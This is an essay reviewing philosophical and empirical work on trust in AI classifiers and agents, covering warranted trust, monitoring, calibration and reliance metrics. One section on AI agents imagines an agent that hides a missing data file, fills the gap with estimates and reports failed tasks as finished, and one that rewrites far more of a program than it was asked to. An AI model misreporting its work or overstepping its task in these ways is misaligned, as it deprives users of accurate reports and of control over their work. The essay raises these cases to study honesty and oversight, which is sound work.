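Zanotti and colleagues agree with Ryan that trust needs more than reliability, but they deny that the extra element has to be the same for machines as for people. They ask what the notion of trustworthy AI is for, and find the answer in the European guidelines, which require fairness, transparency, privacy and human oversight as well as technical robustness. On their view, an AI system deserves trust if it is reliable and meets ethical requirements of this sort, even if it has no goodwill.

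Zanotti and colleagues think "reliable" is too narrow a word for what people want from programs such as software that detects skin cancer. Such programs have matched or beaten doctors in tests, but some do much worse on dark skin. It is usually impossible to reconstruct how they reached a prediction, and if a diagnosis is wrong, it may be unclear who is responsible.

One could object that they have simply given an old word a new meaning. They reply that trust in people and trust in AI are two notions with a common core: both are based on reliability but also need an ethical element, which gives some assurance to a person who is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. They don't want further notions of trust for lifts and thermostats. AI systems are different, they argue, because they are more autonomous, are often opaque and increasingly make or shape decisions that greatly affect people's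 lives.

This avoids the argument against trusting AI without refuting it. Ryan could accept every requirement on the European list and still say that a system meeting them all is reliable, fair and transparent, but that trust is something else. The skin cancer example also helps Zanotti and colleagues less than they suggest. A program that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and a doctor would find this problem by asking which patients she can rely on it for. Some requirements do go beyond reliability. Even a program that is equally accurate for everyone could leave patients with nobody to appeal to when it is wrong. But a hospital could demand a way to appeal without mentioning trust.

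Zanotti and colleagues considered a similar proposal to broaden the notion of reliance to cover ethics. They rejected it partly because it might turn moral questions into technical ones that designers could settle alone. A checklist for trustworthy AI seems to carry the same risk.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

Other philosophers treat trust as a property of reliance rather than a relation that competes with it. They think the useful question is how much trust a case of reliance involves.

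In 2010, Taddeo proposed a model of trust for software agents that work together. An agent divides the number of successful actions a potential partner has performed by the total number, and trusts the partner if the result is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the agent would trust a partner that had succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts but not one that had succeeded in 80. Trust then saves the agent effort, because it supervises the partner less. Giubilini doubts that this is trust, since people who trust each other rarely calculate anything, and sees little point in calling it that.

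*How Much Do You Trust Me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) extended the idea to all reliance, including reliance on people. Its mathematical model of the intensity of trust is based on two principles. The first is that trust falls as monitoring rises, which means spending more resources on overseeing the other party and being ready to step in. The second is that trust rises with the stakes, the paper's term for the gain a person expects from relying. This expected gain grows with the person's confidence that the other party will succeed, and trust grows with it.

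Ferrario's 2025 paper illustrates the point about monitoring with a lung specialist called Bob, who uses an AI system to tell whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but Bob takes much longer. He keeps comparing the system's documentation with the latest research, interrupts other specialists for second opinions, and has had a data engineer build an interface for examining the model's technical details. When his colleagues joke about this, he says you can never be too sure, despite all the evidence that the system is accurate.

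Bob relies on the system as well as the others do, but they trust it more. Suppose he spends ten minutes checking each film and a colleague spends one. After 100 films they have made the same decisions, but Bob's distrust has added 15 hours of checking. For Ferrario, trust measures this kind of efficiency, and some trust exists wherever there is reliance.

Bob's trust can grow in two ways. He may learn enough to check less, or, if hospital rules require him to keep checking, he may become more confident in the system. Ferrario also points out that looking through the special interface lowers Bob's trust at the time, because it takes effort, but may later justify fewer checks. An explanation could have the same effect. It takes time to read, but if it gives a user good grounds for confidence, she may need fewer checks on later cases.

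The account works less well for people who don't check a system because they can't. Suppose that the doctor on the night shift, who followed a classifier she distrusted, also has no time to check its outputs. By the monitoring principle, she trusts it a great deal. Loi and colleagues can answer that she has little confidence in it, so she expects less gain and her trust is lower. But then the two principles have opposite effects on her level of trust, and the result depends on how much weight each gets. Ferrario acknowledges that the model still needs an account of how people form their confidence, and that nobody has yet tested the model systematically.

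The view that all reliance involves some trust also has a philosophical drawback, because it implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him a little and that the women in Potter's example trust their sexist employer. Ferrario accepts this drawback because philosophers have never agreed on what trust adds to reliance, even between people, and because researchers can measure reliance and monitoring.

The main difficulty for users is that Ferrario's example assumes Bob's checks never improve his decisions, while for many users checking is the only way to catch an error. In the 100-film example, a doctor who always adopted the classifier's answer without checking would be very efficient and would get 80 films right. If careful checking let her see which was right whenever she and the classifier disagreed, she would get 90. Less monitoring is an improvement only once extra checks no longer improve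 decisions, and a user can't tell from feeling confident that she has reached this point.

### Reliability without trust

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, accept that AI systems can't be morally trustworthy and argue that users lose nothing by it. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which American child welfare workers use when someone reports that a child is being mistreated. The tool gives the case a score out of 20 for the long-term likelihood that child welfare services will become involved. If the score is high enough, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise, the screener handling the report decides whether to open one.

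Dorsch and Deroy ask whether it would help the screener if a morally perfect person took over the tool's job. The screener would still have to decide whether to accept each score, and the person's good character would not help her decide, because a good person can misjudge which children are at risk. An amoral expert with sound statistics might do better. So even if engineers could give an AI system a conscience, the screener would be no better at spotting its mistakes.

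They argue that she really needs a sign of how far to rely on each score. They want the tool to show its confidence as a second number, because a score of 18 out of 20 means something different at 80 percent confidence than at 20 percent. They also want it to explain what the result depended on, such as a parent's recent charges for substance abuse, and how the result would have changed without those charges. They cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people judge when to rely on an AI system.

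Dorsch and Deroy's proposal is sensible, but the F1 score, one of the numbers they recommend, can't show a doctor which outputs to doubt. It combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged. If a classifier flags 40 films for pneumonia, 30 of them correctly, and misses 10 other cases, both shares are 0.75 and so is the F1 score. Like accuracy, this figure describes the whole set of films, not any single one. They also mention the probabilities that many models give for each category, which vary from case to case but are often too close to 0 or 1.

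Even a well-calibrated confidence score reflects only the information the model has. Parents in custody battles sometimes report each other repeatedly, and screeners know to be wary of this. The Allegheny tool tends to rate a case as more severe as reports add up, and it has no access to the callers' motives. It could therefore give such a family a wrong score with high confidence, and the screener would need her own knowledge to notice the error.

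Dorsch and Deroy do think trust is useful between people. Suppose you ask your partner to cut your hair. They have never done it before, so you can't call them reliable at it, but you know they care about you and will be careful. Their good character partly makes up for their lack of a record. Dorsch and Deroy say this situation doesn't arise with the systems they discuss, because developers train these on data with known answers and can measure how well they do.

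### When the machine is a partner

The question of trust arises with AI agents, which are general-purpose models that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. A classifier that assists a doctor does the same job thousands of times, and the doctor sees each output before acting on it. An agent may get a task that nobody has given it before and work on it alone for hours. It makes many choices that the user never sees, and the user learns about most of them from the agent's own report.

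Baier's account of trust suits the work of AI agents better than that of classifiers. She compares trusting to entrusting, in which one person leaves something she cares about with another and gives them some discretion over how to look after it. In her later lectures, *Trust*, she describes a belief in the other person's goodwill and competence as the basis for giving them this discretion. Goodwill alone is not enough. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He means well, but he has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him. An AI agent told to fix one error in a program would make the same mistake if it also rewrote half the program.

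A user who gives an agent discretion also depends on it to report what went wrong. For example, an agent asked to summarise a company's sales might find one month's file missing, estimate that month's figures from the others and hand over a report that doesn't mention the gap.

Omissions like these can do more damage than a higher rate of failure. Suppose one agent fails at 5 tasks in 100 and says so each time, while another fails at only 2 but reports all 100 as finished. The first agent's user knows which 5 tasks to do again. The second agent's user would have to check all 100 to find the 2 failures, and since every report looks fine, she probably won't check any.

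An agent can produce the words of a promise without being bound by it. It is still natural to describe the second user as betrayed, particularly if the agent had told her that it would report any problems, because a human colleague who wrote that would have made a commitment in Hawley's sense. Jacovi and colleagues hold that reliance turns into trust once a person attributes intent to a system, but a user can be wrong about a system's intentions. Ryan's paper doesn't settle the matter for agents, because it deals only with AI built for limited tasks and calls more general systems speculative. Its reasons would still apply to an agent that feels nothing and can't answer for what it does. Anyone who says that such an agent deserves trust in Baier's or Hawley's sense has to explain what is different about it, beyond its ability to make fluent promises.

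Ryan's point about responsibility also applies to agents. The company that builds an agent decides how to train and instruct it, including what it should report. A user who loses a week's work because the agent didn't report a missing file therefore has good reason to complain to that company.

Users can have evidence that an agent is candid without knowing whether it has goodwill. Developers can set tasks with obstacles, such as a missing file or a locked database, and count how often the agent's report mentions them. This extends Dorsch and Deroy's approach from confidence in a single output to honesty about a whole piece of work. But the count covers only the obstacles that developers thought to test. When an agent meets a new one, the user is again like someone who lets an untrained partner cut their hair, except that she can't assume the agent cares about the result.

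## When trust in a classifier is warranted

A doctor who trusts a pneumonia classifier may have good reasons, or she may just like its interface. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) tried to define the difference in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Their account depends on what the user risks, what she trusts the system to do, and whether the system's ability to do it causes her trust. It doesn't require the system to have goodwill or moral obligations.

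### Risk and contracts

Trust requires vulnerability, as in Lee and See's definition. The user must regard some outcome as bad and believe that the system could cause it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who uses a credit-scoring program. She risks lending to an applicant who has a good score but may still default. The applicant risks being refused a loan he deserves or being charged too much for one.

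Many experiments fail this requirement because the participants already know the answer or lose nothing if the system is wrong. Jacovi and colleagues compared seven text datasets used to study explanations of language models. They considered how long the texts were and how much harm a wrong answer could do, and found only two or three datasets suitable for studying trust. In one of these, the task is to determine from a clinical trial report whether a treatment had an effect. The reports are long, so a reader has a reason to rely on the system.

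The user must also trust the system to do something specific, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. They took the idea partly from Hawley's commitment account of trust. A contract might be to label adults' X-rays correctly, or to make no more errors for one racial group than for another. The contract need not be the task the developers had in mind. Researchers might still use a model that is useless for diagnosis to find correlations in patient data worth investigating.

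A person can trust a system to fulfill one contract but not another, and a single trust rating would hide the difference. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who is positive that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally confident that it will crash on long ones. He could easily say how much he trusts it with each kind of document, but he would have no good answer for the program overall.

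### A classifier no better than chance

The most common contract is that the classifier will be correct. To illustrate this, Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier with two categories that does no better than a coin toss overall but is right more often for some people than others. Suppose it predicts whether loan applicants will repay, and a loan officer has 100 applications, half from existing customers and half from new ones.

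| | Applications | Classifier right | What the officer does | Officer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | 50 | 45 | Follows the classifier | 45 |
| New customers | 50 | 5 | Chooses the opposite answer | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | | 90 |

An officer who knows the pattern separating the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones can use it to get 90 applications right, while one who knows only that it is 50 percent accurate has no reason to use it. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means believing that such patterns are available to the user, not that the model performs well in general.

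The arithmetic works only with two categories. If a classifier had to choose among ten lung diseases, knowing its answer was wrong would still leave nine possibilities. Users are also unlikely to meet a classifier that is wrong this reliably, because a developer who noticed the pattern would reverse its output for new customers.

In a milder, more realistic version, the classifier is right about 45 of the 50 existing customers and 25 of the 50 new ones. Reversing its answers for new customers would gain nothing, but the officer would know when to ignore them. If she can judge 35 of the 50 new customers correctly by herself, she gets 80 applications right by following the classifier only for existing customers, compared with 70 by always following it. She needs only a record of the classifier's results for each group to do this, not an understanding of its reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues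 note that calibrated scores could also help users in this way.

### Trust with the right cause

A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep the contract, regardless of what people think of the system. A user's trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes that trust. We can test this by asking whether the user's trust would change if that ability changed.

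Jacovi and colleagues use a polished interface to illustrate unwarranted trust. A company with a large budget can afford both a polished interface and a good model, so the two often go together, but the interface doesn't make the model accurate. A doctor who trusts a classifier because its interface looks professional would trust it just as much if an engineer replaced the model with a coin toss and left the interface unchanged.

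If a user's trust in a classifier doesn't depend on how well it performs, her trust is unwarranted even if the classifier is excellent. She is lucky, and for now she makes the same decisions as a colleague who trusts the classifier because he has checked its results. But if a software update made the classifier worse, his trust would fall once he saw the new results, and hers would not. Jacovi and colleagues therefore warn that a user's success in predicting what a system will do doesn't prove that her trust is warranted.

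Later work doesn't always keep this causal meaning. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) repeats it, but also arranges warranted and unwarranted trust and distrust in a two-by-two table. A reader could easily take the table to mean that all trust in a good system is warranted, including the lucky doctor's trust.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) uses "warranted trust" to mean switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. Participants with experience of AI who read text explanations did this in 51.1 percent of the cases where they could. That figure alone can't show that the AI's quality influenced them, because a person who always switched would score 100 percent. The same participants switched to the AI's answer in 36.9 percent of the cases where it was wrong, and the gap between the two figures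 is better evidence that quality had an influence.

### Warranted distrust

A user distrusts a system if she believes it can't keep a contract and therefore refuses to be vulnerable to the system. Her distrust is warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it. Distrust is different from having no trust, since a doctor who has never heard of a classifier neither trusts nor distrusts it.

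Warranted distrust helps people use imperfect systems. A loan officer who rightly distrusts a classifier's answers about new customers can still use it for existing ones. Without that distrust, she would have to either follow it for every customer or stop using it.

In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) argue that researchers have neglected this benefit. Lowering a user's trust makes her less likely to follow any output, right or wrong, but she needs reasons not to follow particular ones. They cite psychological experiments by Posten and Gino in which people in a state of distrust remembered more than people in a state of trust, perhaps because distrust draws attention to differences. In one experiment, people in the trusting state accepted more misinformation. These experiments weren't about AI, so they only suggest that a distrustful doctor would catch more of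 a classifier's errors.

Peters and Visser also think trust and distrust are separate dimensions, as the questionnaire study by Scharowski and colleagues suggested. Jacovi and colleagues treat distrust as "trust in the negative scenario", which makes the two opposites. Contracts can explain some cases where a person seems to both trust and distrust a system. The loan officer trusts the classifier about existing customers and distrusts it about new ones, and a questionnaire about "the system" would pick up both attitudes. Contracts less easily explain a doctor who expects the classifier to be right about a patient but still watches it with suspicion.

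### Two sources of warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways a system's quality can cause trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its outputs, and that process has to fit what she already regards as good reasoning. Intrinsic trust resembles a patient's trust in a doctor who backs a claim with respected studies. The patient needn't understand the studies, as long as she knows they are respectable and support the claim.

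A user's ideas about good reasoning can be very simple. She may think the number of commas in a text shouldn't affect how a classifier labels it, and trust the classifier more on learning that it ignores commas. But she needs some such idea to judge whether a classifier reasons well. A small decision tree is easy to follow because it reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, but a lay person could follow every step of one that diagnoses a rare disease and still have no idea whether the questions are the right ones.

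The explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. If a program gave the same sensible-sounding reasons whatever the model did, a doctor who agreed with them would still agree after the model got worse.

Extrinsic trust comes from evidence of how the system behaves, much as a patient may trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence can take several forms:

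- An expert can vouch for the system. The expert may have examined it without ever depending on it, and the user needs grounds for trusting the expert.
- The system can build up a record in use. Such cases are the most realistic, but nobody can choose which ones come up, and the right answers may never become known.
- Developers can use test sets. These are less realistic, but developers can design them for a particular contract, for example by comparing results for people of different races.

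Test results justify trust in a classifier only if the labels are right, the test cases resemble those the user will meet, and the measure fits the contract. The last condition can be hard to meet when the contract requires fairness. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 20 of 100 in another. A classifier that is always right approves 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. It passes a test of equal error rates but fails a test of equal approval rates, and one could defend either test as a measure of fairness.

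Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, had the same problem with a chatbot for legal, financial and hiring tasks. Their program kept a running estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness, which started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general benchmark. They later listed this starting point among the faults of their design, because it was not evidence of how trustworthy the chatbot was on the participants' tasks.

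### A three-step test

Asking users whether they trust a system can't reveal whether their trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment instead:

1. Measure the user's trust.
2. Change the system's real quality, for example by handicapping the model or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure the user's trust again.

The more a user's trust changes when a classifier's accuracy changes, the more of that trust was warranted. For example, researchers could give a doctor a classifier that is right on 80 films in 100, then after a month replace it with one that is right on 60, without telling her or changing the screen. If her trust fell, at least part of it had depended on the classifier's accuracy.

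If her trust stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret. Her trust may never have depended on accuracy, or she may not yet have learned the true diagnoses and would have lost trust once she did. The definition of warranted trust requires only that a change in quality could in theory change her trust, but an experiment can detect only changes that happen before it ends.

The definition also doesn't specify the direction in which trust should change. Suppose the worse classifier gives more extreme scores, and the doctor trusts it more because it seems more certain. Her trust has changed because the classifier's quality changed, but that trust isn't warranted. The test should also require that trust rise when the system improves and fall when it gets worse. Even then, researchers can't tell from the size of the change whether she trusts the classifier as much as its performance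 warrants.

Jones and colleagues came close to running this test in the third of their chatbot experiments, with 420 students. The chatbot had been right in all four earlier conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt very sure of. Some students learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did. These are the shares of students who gave up their right answer after talking to the chatbot:

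| | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

When students learned the answers, the chatbot's record changed how often they followed it by 46 percentage points. Among students who didn't learn the answers, those with the worse chatbot followed it slightly more often, though that difference could be due to chance. So the chatbot's quality affected what students did only when they could find out about it.

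The experiment measured reliance more directly than trust, and it compared different students rather than the same students before and after a change. The difference between reliance and trust matters here because, in an earlier experiment in the series, students without feedback rated the always-wrong chatbot as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale) but followed it almost as often. In the fifth conversation, 89 percent switched to the always-wrong chatbot's answer, compared with 90 percent for the always-right chatbot.

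Ding and colleagues had hidden observers introduce flaws into some of a chatbot's answers while people were using it. A program estimated each person's trust, mostly from whether they accepted the answers. The estimate didn't change after 16 of the 25 flaws. After nine corrections, it rose five times and fell three times. The falls may have happened because a correction can draw attention to a flaw the user had missed. The study had only 15 participants and no comparison group, and an estimate based so heavily on acceptance could easily miss a small loss of trust.

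Users place some trust in a system before they have any evidence about it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people estimated an AI system's accuracy from 0 to 100 before seeing any results. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation was associated with an estimate about 7 points higher. The system's quality can't have caused that difference. Jacovi and colleagues left users' personal attributes to future work, but their test could help identify trust that comes only from a person's general attitude, since it should stay the same when the system changes.

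### Who states the contract

Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state openly which contracts their systems can fulfill, because users may otherwise assume contracts the developers never intended. In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) also says that designers typically specify the contracts, such as "maintain accuracy above 90%".

A developer could honestly meet that contract and still fail the user. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 X-rays and is right on 855 of 900 from adults and 55 of 100 from children. Its overall accuracy is 91%, so it meets the contract. A children's doctor who reads "above 90%" will naturally assume that the figure applies to her patients, for whom the classifier is only slightly better than a coin toss. She is then trusting the classifier to meet a different contract, above 90% accuracy on children, which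 nobody offered her and the classifier can't meet.

Letting users state the contract would not solve the problem, because a doctor wants a correct answer about the patient in front of her, and no developer can promise that. A hospital might be better placed to write the contract. It knows who its patients are, and it can test the classifier on its own past cases, as Bernstein and colleagues recommend.

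The hospital may choose the threshold, which also affects whether the system can meet the contract. The same model might catch 95 percent of pneumonia cases at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.6. Tumminelli, Caltagirone and colleagues (2025) argue that trustworthiness belongs to a network that includes people and not to the artefact alone, which fits this case well. Jacovi and colleagues' definition could allow for the hospital's role if "the system" included the threshold and the people who set it. The causal test would then have to cover their decisions as well as the model.

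Jacovi and colleagues say their definition of warranted trust doesn't apply to users who trust a classifier because they trust the company that made it, which they class as trust between people. But many users know much more about a company's reputation than about its model's test results, so the definition leaves out a common reason for trusting AI.

### Users who can't judge the reasoning

Intrinsic trust depends on knowledge that the user may not have. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students discussed questions with a chatbot and never learned the correct answers. The first conversation was about a question they had felt very confident about, and the chatbot had no track record yet. When it disagreed with them, 88 percent switched if it was right and 54 percent if it was wrong, so they could apparently tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. People usually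 want advice on questions they are unsure about, but in the final conversation, about the question they had felt least sure of, students were no more likely to switch when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people a language model's answers to very hard exam problems. They deliberately recruited people who couldn't check the answers, high-school graduates who knew basic maths, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 61 percent of the right ones and, going by the paper's accuracy figures, about 53 percent of the wrong ones. Another group also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model had generated before answering. They accepted 76 percent of the right answers and about 55 percent of the wrong ones.

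Palod and colleagues conclude that the traces were persuasive but not informative. This seems a little harsh, since acceptance rose much more for right answers than for wrong ones. But with only 25 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, and people who read the traces still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The traces may also fail the faithfulness requirement, because there is evidence that such text doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

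Expertise doesn't remove the problem entirely, because experts can be wrong about what good reasoning looks like. A doctor may approve of a classifier that uses the same signs she does, and so trust it most on the X-rays where they make the same mistake. She may also reject a classifier that uses a real sign of disease that she doesn't know about.

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) questions the assumption that people trust what they understand, and suggests that they may also need trust because explanation is difficult. If so, the users who most need to trust a system are often those who can't get intrinsic trust from an explanation. They would have to rely on extrinsic evidence, such as test results or the opinion of someone who can judge the reasoning.

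### Evidence that goes out of date

Extrinsic evidence describes how a classifier performed in the past. The model that Zech and colleagues tested ranked films well at the hospitals it was trained on and less well in Indiana. Performance can also drop within one hospital if it buys a new scanner or starts admitting different patients. A doctor who trusted the classifier because of its test results had good grounds when the tests were done. If nobody repeats them, the classifier can get worse while she continues to trust it based on the old results.

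Ferrario builds this decline into a simple model of trustworthiness. In his example, a system has level 1 while its accuracy is at least 90 percent, level 0.5 from 70 to just under 90 percent, and level 0 below that. Designers retrain the system when its level drops too far. However, contracts stated as thresholds can hide a large rise in errors. If accuracy in this example fell from 99 to 91 percent, errors would rise from 1 case in 100 to 9, but the level would still be 1, and a user who saw only the level would have no reason to trust the system less.

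After a classifier is retrained, the evidence for trusting the old version may not apply to the new one. In Ferrario's view, a retrained system is still the same system if it does the same job under the same contracts and is trustworthy to a compatible degree. A classifier can therefore keep its name after retraining and no longer be the one the doctor came to trust. These criteria help a hospital decide what to check, but someone still has to test the new version to find out whether it meets them.

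Some fields may have no right answers to test against. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) addresses this by using four levels of behavioural tests to determine how widely the support for a single language model recommendation holds. The recommendation may have no support in the user's situation, support only in some more specific versions of it, or support throughout the situation and even beyond it. The tests give users more specific information than a general record, but a recommendation could pass all of them and still be wrong. The paper itself treats warrant as separate from correctness.

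### Whether intent makes the difference

Jacovi and colleagues argue that reliance on an AI system becomes trust when people attribute intent to the system, even though it has no real intent. People think of AI, unlike a stool, as having a human-like reasoning process.

The condition that users see the classifier as trying to help them has little effect on the rest of Jacovi and colleagues' account. Suppose one doctor sees the classifier this way and another sees it as a formula. Both have read the same test results, depend on it for the same patients, and would stop relying on it if its results got worse. On this account, the first doctor trusts the classifier and the second only relies on it. Yet they have equally good grounds for depending on it, and the three-step test would give the same result for both. The test would even work for Nguyen's climbing rope. The contract is to hold the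 climber's weight, and her confidence is warranted if she would lose it when the rope frayed.

Philosophers who want trust to involve more than reliance are unlikely to accept attributed intent as the extra element. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) reaches a conclusion like Ryan's with a different argument. It argues that trust helps people deal with vulnerability because the trusted party can respond to being trusted, which AI systems built for narrow tasks can't do, whatever their users imagine. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) objects, much as Giubilini does, that such views limit our ability to distrust AI. That would be a real loss on Jacovi and colleagues' account, in which warranted distrust lets people use imperfect systems safely.

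Attributing intent to a system could create unwarranted trust, as a polished interface could. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students talked with the chatbot, while others saw only a message stating its answer. In the final round, where the answer was always wrong, 42 percent accepted it after a conversation, compared with 17 percent after the message alone. The conversations also contained arguments, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference came from the feeling of talking to someone.

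## Calibrating trust and measuring appropriate reliance

A user can trust a classifier for good reasons and still trust it too much or too little. A doctor who has read the test results may expect the classifier to be right on 95 of 100 X-rays when 80 would be realistic. Even if she expects 80, she still has to decide what to do about each X-ray, and she can have the right level of trust without being able to spot the wrong answers.

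### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability "overtrust" and trust that falls short of it "distrust", but "undertrust" is clearer here because Jacovi and colleagues use "distrust" differently. This kind of calibration is separate from the calibration of a classifier's scores. Calibrated trust can still be unwarranted, because a user can reach the right level by luck.

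Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. Suppose a doctor uses three classifiers that get 60, 80 and 95 films right out of 100, but she expects them to get 78, 80 and 82 right. Her trust in the second is perfectly calibrated, but her resolution is poor, because the best classifier gets 35 more films right than the worst and she expects it to get only 4 more.

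Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or function of a system. A doctor who expects the classifier in the previous section to be 91 percent accurate for every patient is calibrated on average, but she slightly undertrusts it on adults and badly overtrusts it on children. Trust can also be specific in time, meaning that it changes as the system changes.

Perfect specificity would mean knowing, for each film, whether to accept the classifier's answer. Nobody has that, but even a partial ability to tell can be more useful than trust that matches the classifier's average accuracy.

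### Three doctors and 100 films

In the earlier example, a doctor and a classifier agree on 70 of 100 films and are right on 60 of those. On the other 30, the classifier is right 20 times and the doctor 10 times. Suppose three doctors all have this record, and none changes an answer that the classifier shares.

Adams always follows the classifier, so she gets 60 + 20 = 80 films right. Brown has heard that the classifier is 80 percent accurate and follows it on 80 percent of the disagreements, which she picks at random. She accepts 16 of the 20 right answers and rejects 2 of the 10 wrong ones, for a total of 60 + 16 + 2 = 78. Clark looks again at each disputed film. She accepts 90 percent of the right answers and rejects 70 percent of the wrong ones, for a total of 60 + 18 + 7 = 85.

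| | Disagreements on which she switches | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice resisted | Films right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 30 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |
| Brown | 24 | 16 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 78 |
| Clark | 21 | 18 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 85 |
| Perfect judgement | 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 90 |

Brown gets fewer films right than Adams, who never exercises judgement, even though her rate of following the advice matches the classifier's accuracy and so looks well calibrated. Clark follows the advice least often of the three and gets the most films right. Even a doctor with perfect judgement about the disagreements would get only 90 films right, because on the other 10 the doctor and the classifier make the same mistake.

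Whether anyone could reach 90 depends on the kind of errors the classifier makes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) adopt a distinction from automation research between systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, and random errors, which have no pattern. If all the classifier's errors were random, Clark's second look would not help, and the best policy would be to follow either Clark or the classifier, whichever was right more often.

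### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure the ability that Clark has and Brown lacks with two shares:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Adams has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0. Brown has 0.8 and 0.2, and Clark has 0.9 and 0.7.

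Either share alone can mislead, because a user can maximise the first by always following advice and the second by always ignoring it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation.

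The sum of the two shares is a rough test of whether a user can tell right advice from wrong. Someone who follows advice at random accepts both kinds equally often, so her shares add up to 1. Brown's shares add up to 1 and Clark's to 1.6.

This test suggests a different reading of one of Schemmer and colleagues' own results. They had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing a classifier's answer. The classifier was 86 percent accurate overall, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. People who saw only its answers had a relative AI reliance of 30 percent and a relative self-reliance of 72 percent. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these people rejected 72 percent of the wrong advice and 70 percent of the right advice, so they seem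 to have been reluctant to change their minds whether the classifier was right or wrong. People who also saw which words had influenced the classifier had a relative AI reliance of 39 percent and a relative self-reliance of 69 percent, which suggests slightly better judgement.

Schemmer and colleagues say that reliance is appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, a result known as complementary performance. In the X-ray example, this means getting more than 80 films right. A doctor who accepts 90 percent of the right advice can pass 80 by resisting just over 20 percent of the wrong advice. If she accepts only 60 percent of the right advice, she has to resist more than 80 percent of the wrong advice. If she accepts half or less, she can't pass 80 even by resisting all the wrong advice.

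Some researchers prefer a single figure. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) includes the share of initial disagreements that end in the right final answer. Adams scores 67 percent, Brown 60 percent and Clark 83 percent. This ranks the doctors correctly but doesn't show what kind of mistake each one makes.

The two shares also need adjusting when answers aren't simply right or wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) adapts them to advice from language models. When the task is to estimate a number, wrong advice can still be closer to the true value than the person's first estimate, and switching to it counts as good reliance. On multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, every wrong option is equally wrong, so a person who follows the advice from one wrong answer to another has overrelied.

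### Three views of the same decision

Researchers disagree about which decisions count as appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis found three views in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments used what they call the traditional view, in which users should end up with the right answer whatever they thought at first. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' "appropriateness" view, which counts only cases where the user's first answer and the advice differ. The other two used a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the user was beneficial or detrimental.

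There are eight possible combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice and a right or wrong final answer. The three views give very different names to some of them:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
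| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |

The first row causes the most trouble. If a doctor closes the classifier's window, reads all 100 films herself, and makes the same mistake as the classifier on 10 of them, the traditional view counts those 10 films as overreliance, even though she never looked at the classifier. The appropriateness view avoids this by leaving those films out. In the third row, the dominance view classes the best possible use of advice as "over-reliance", though a beneficial kind. A reader who compared overreliance figures from experiments that used different views could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

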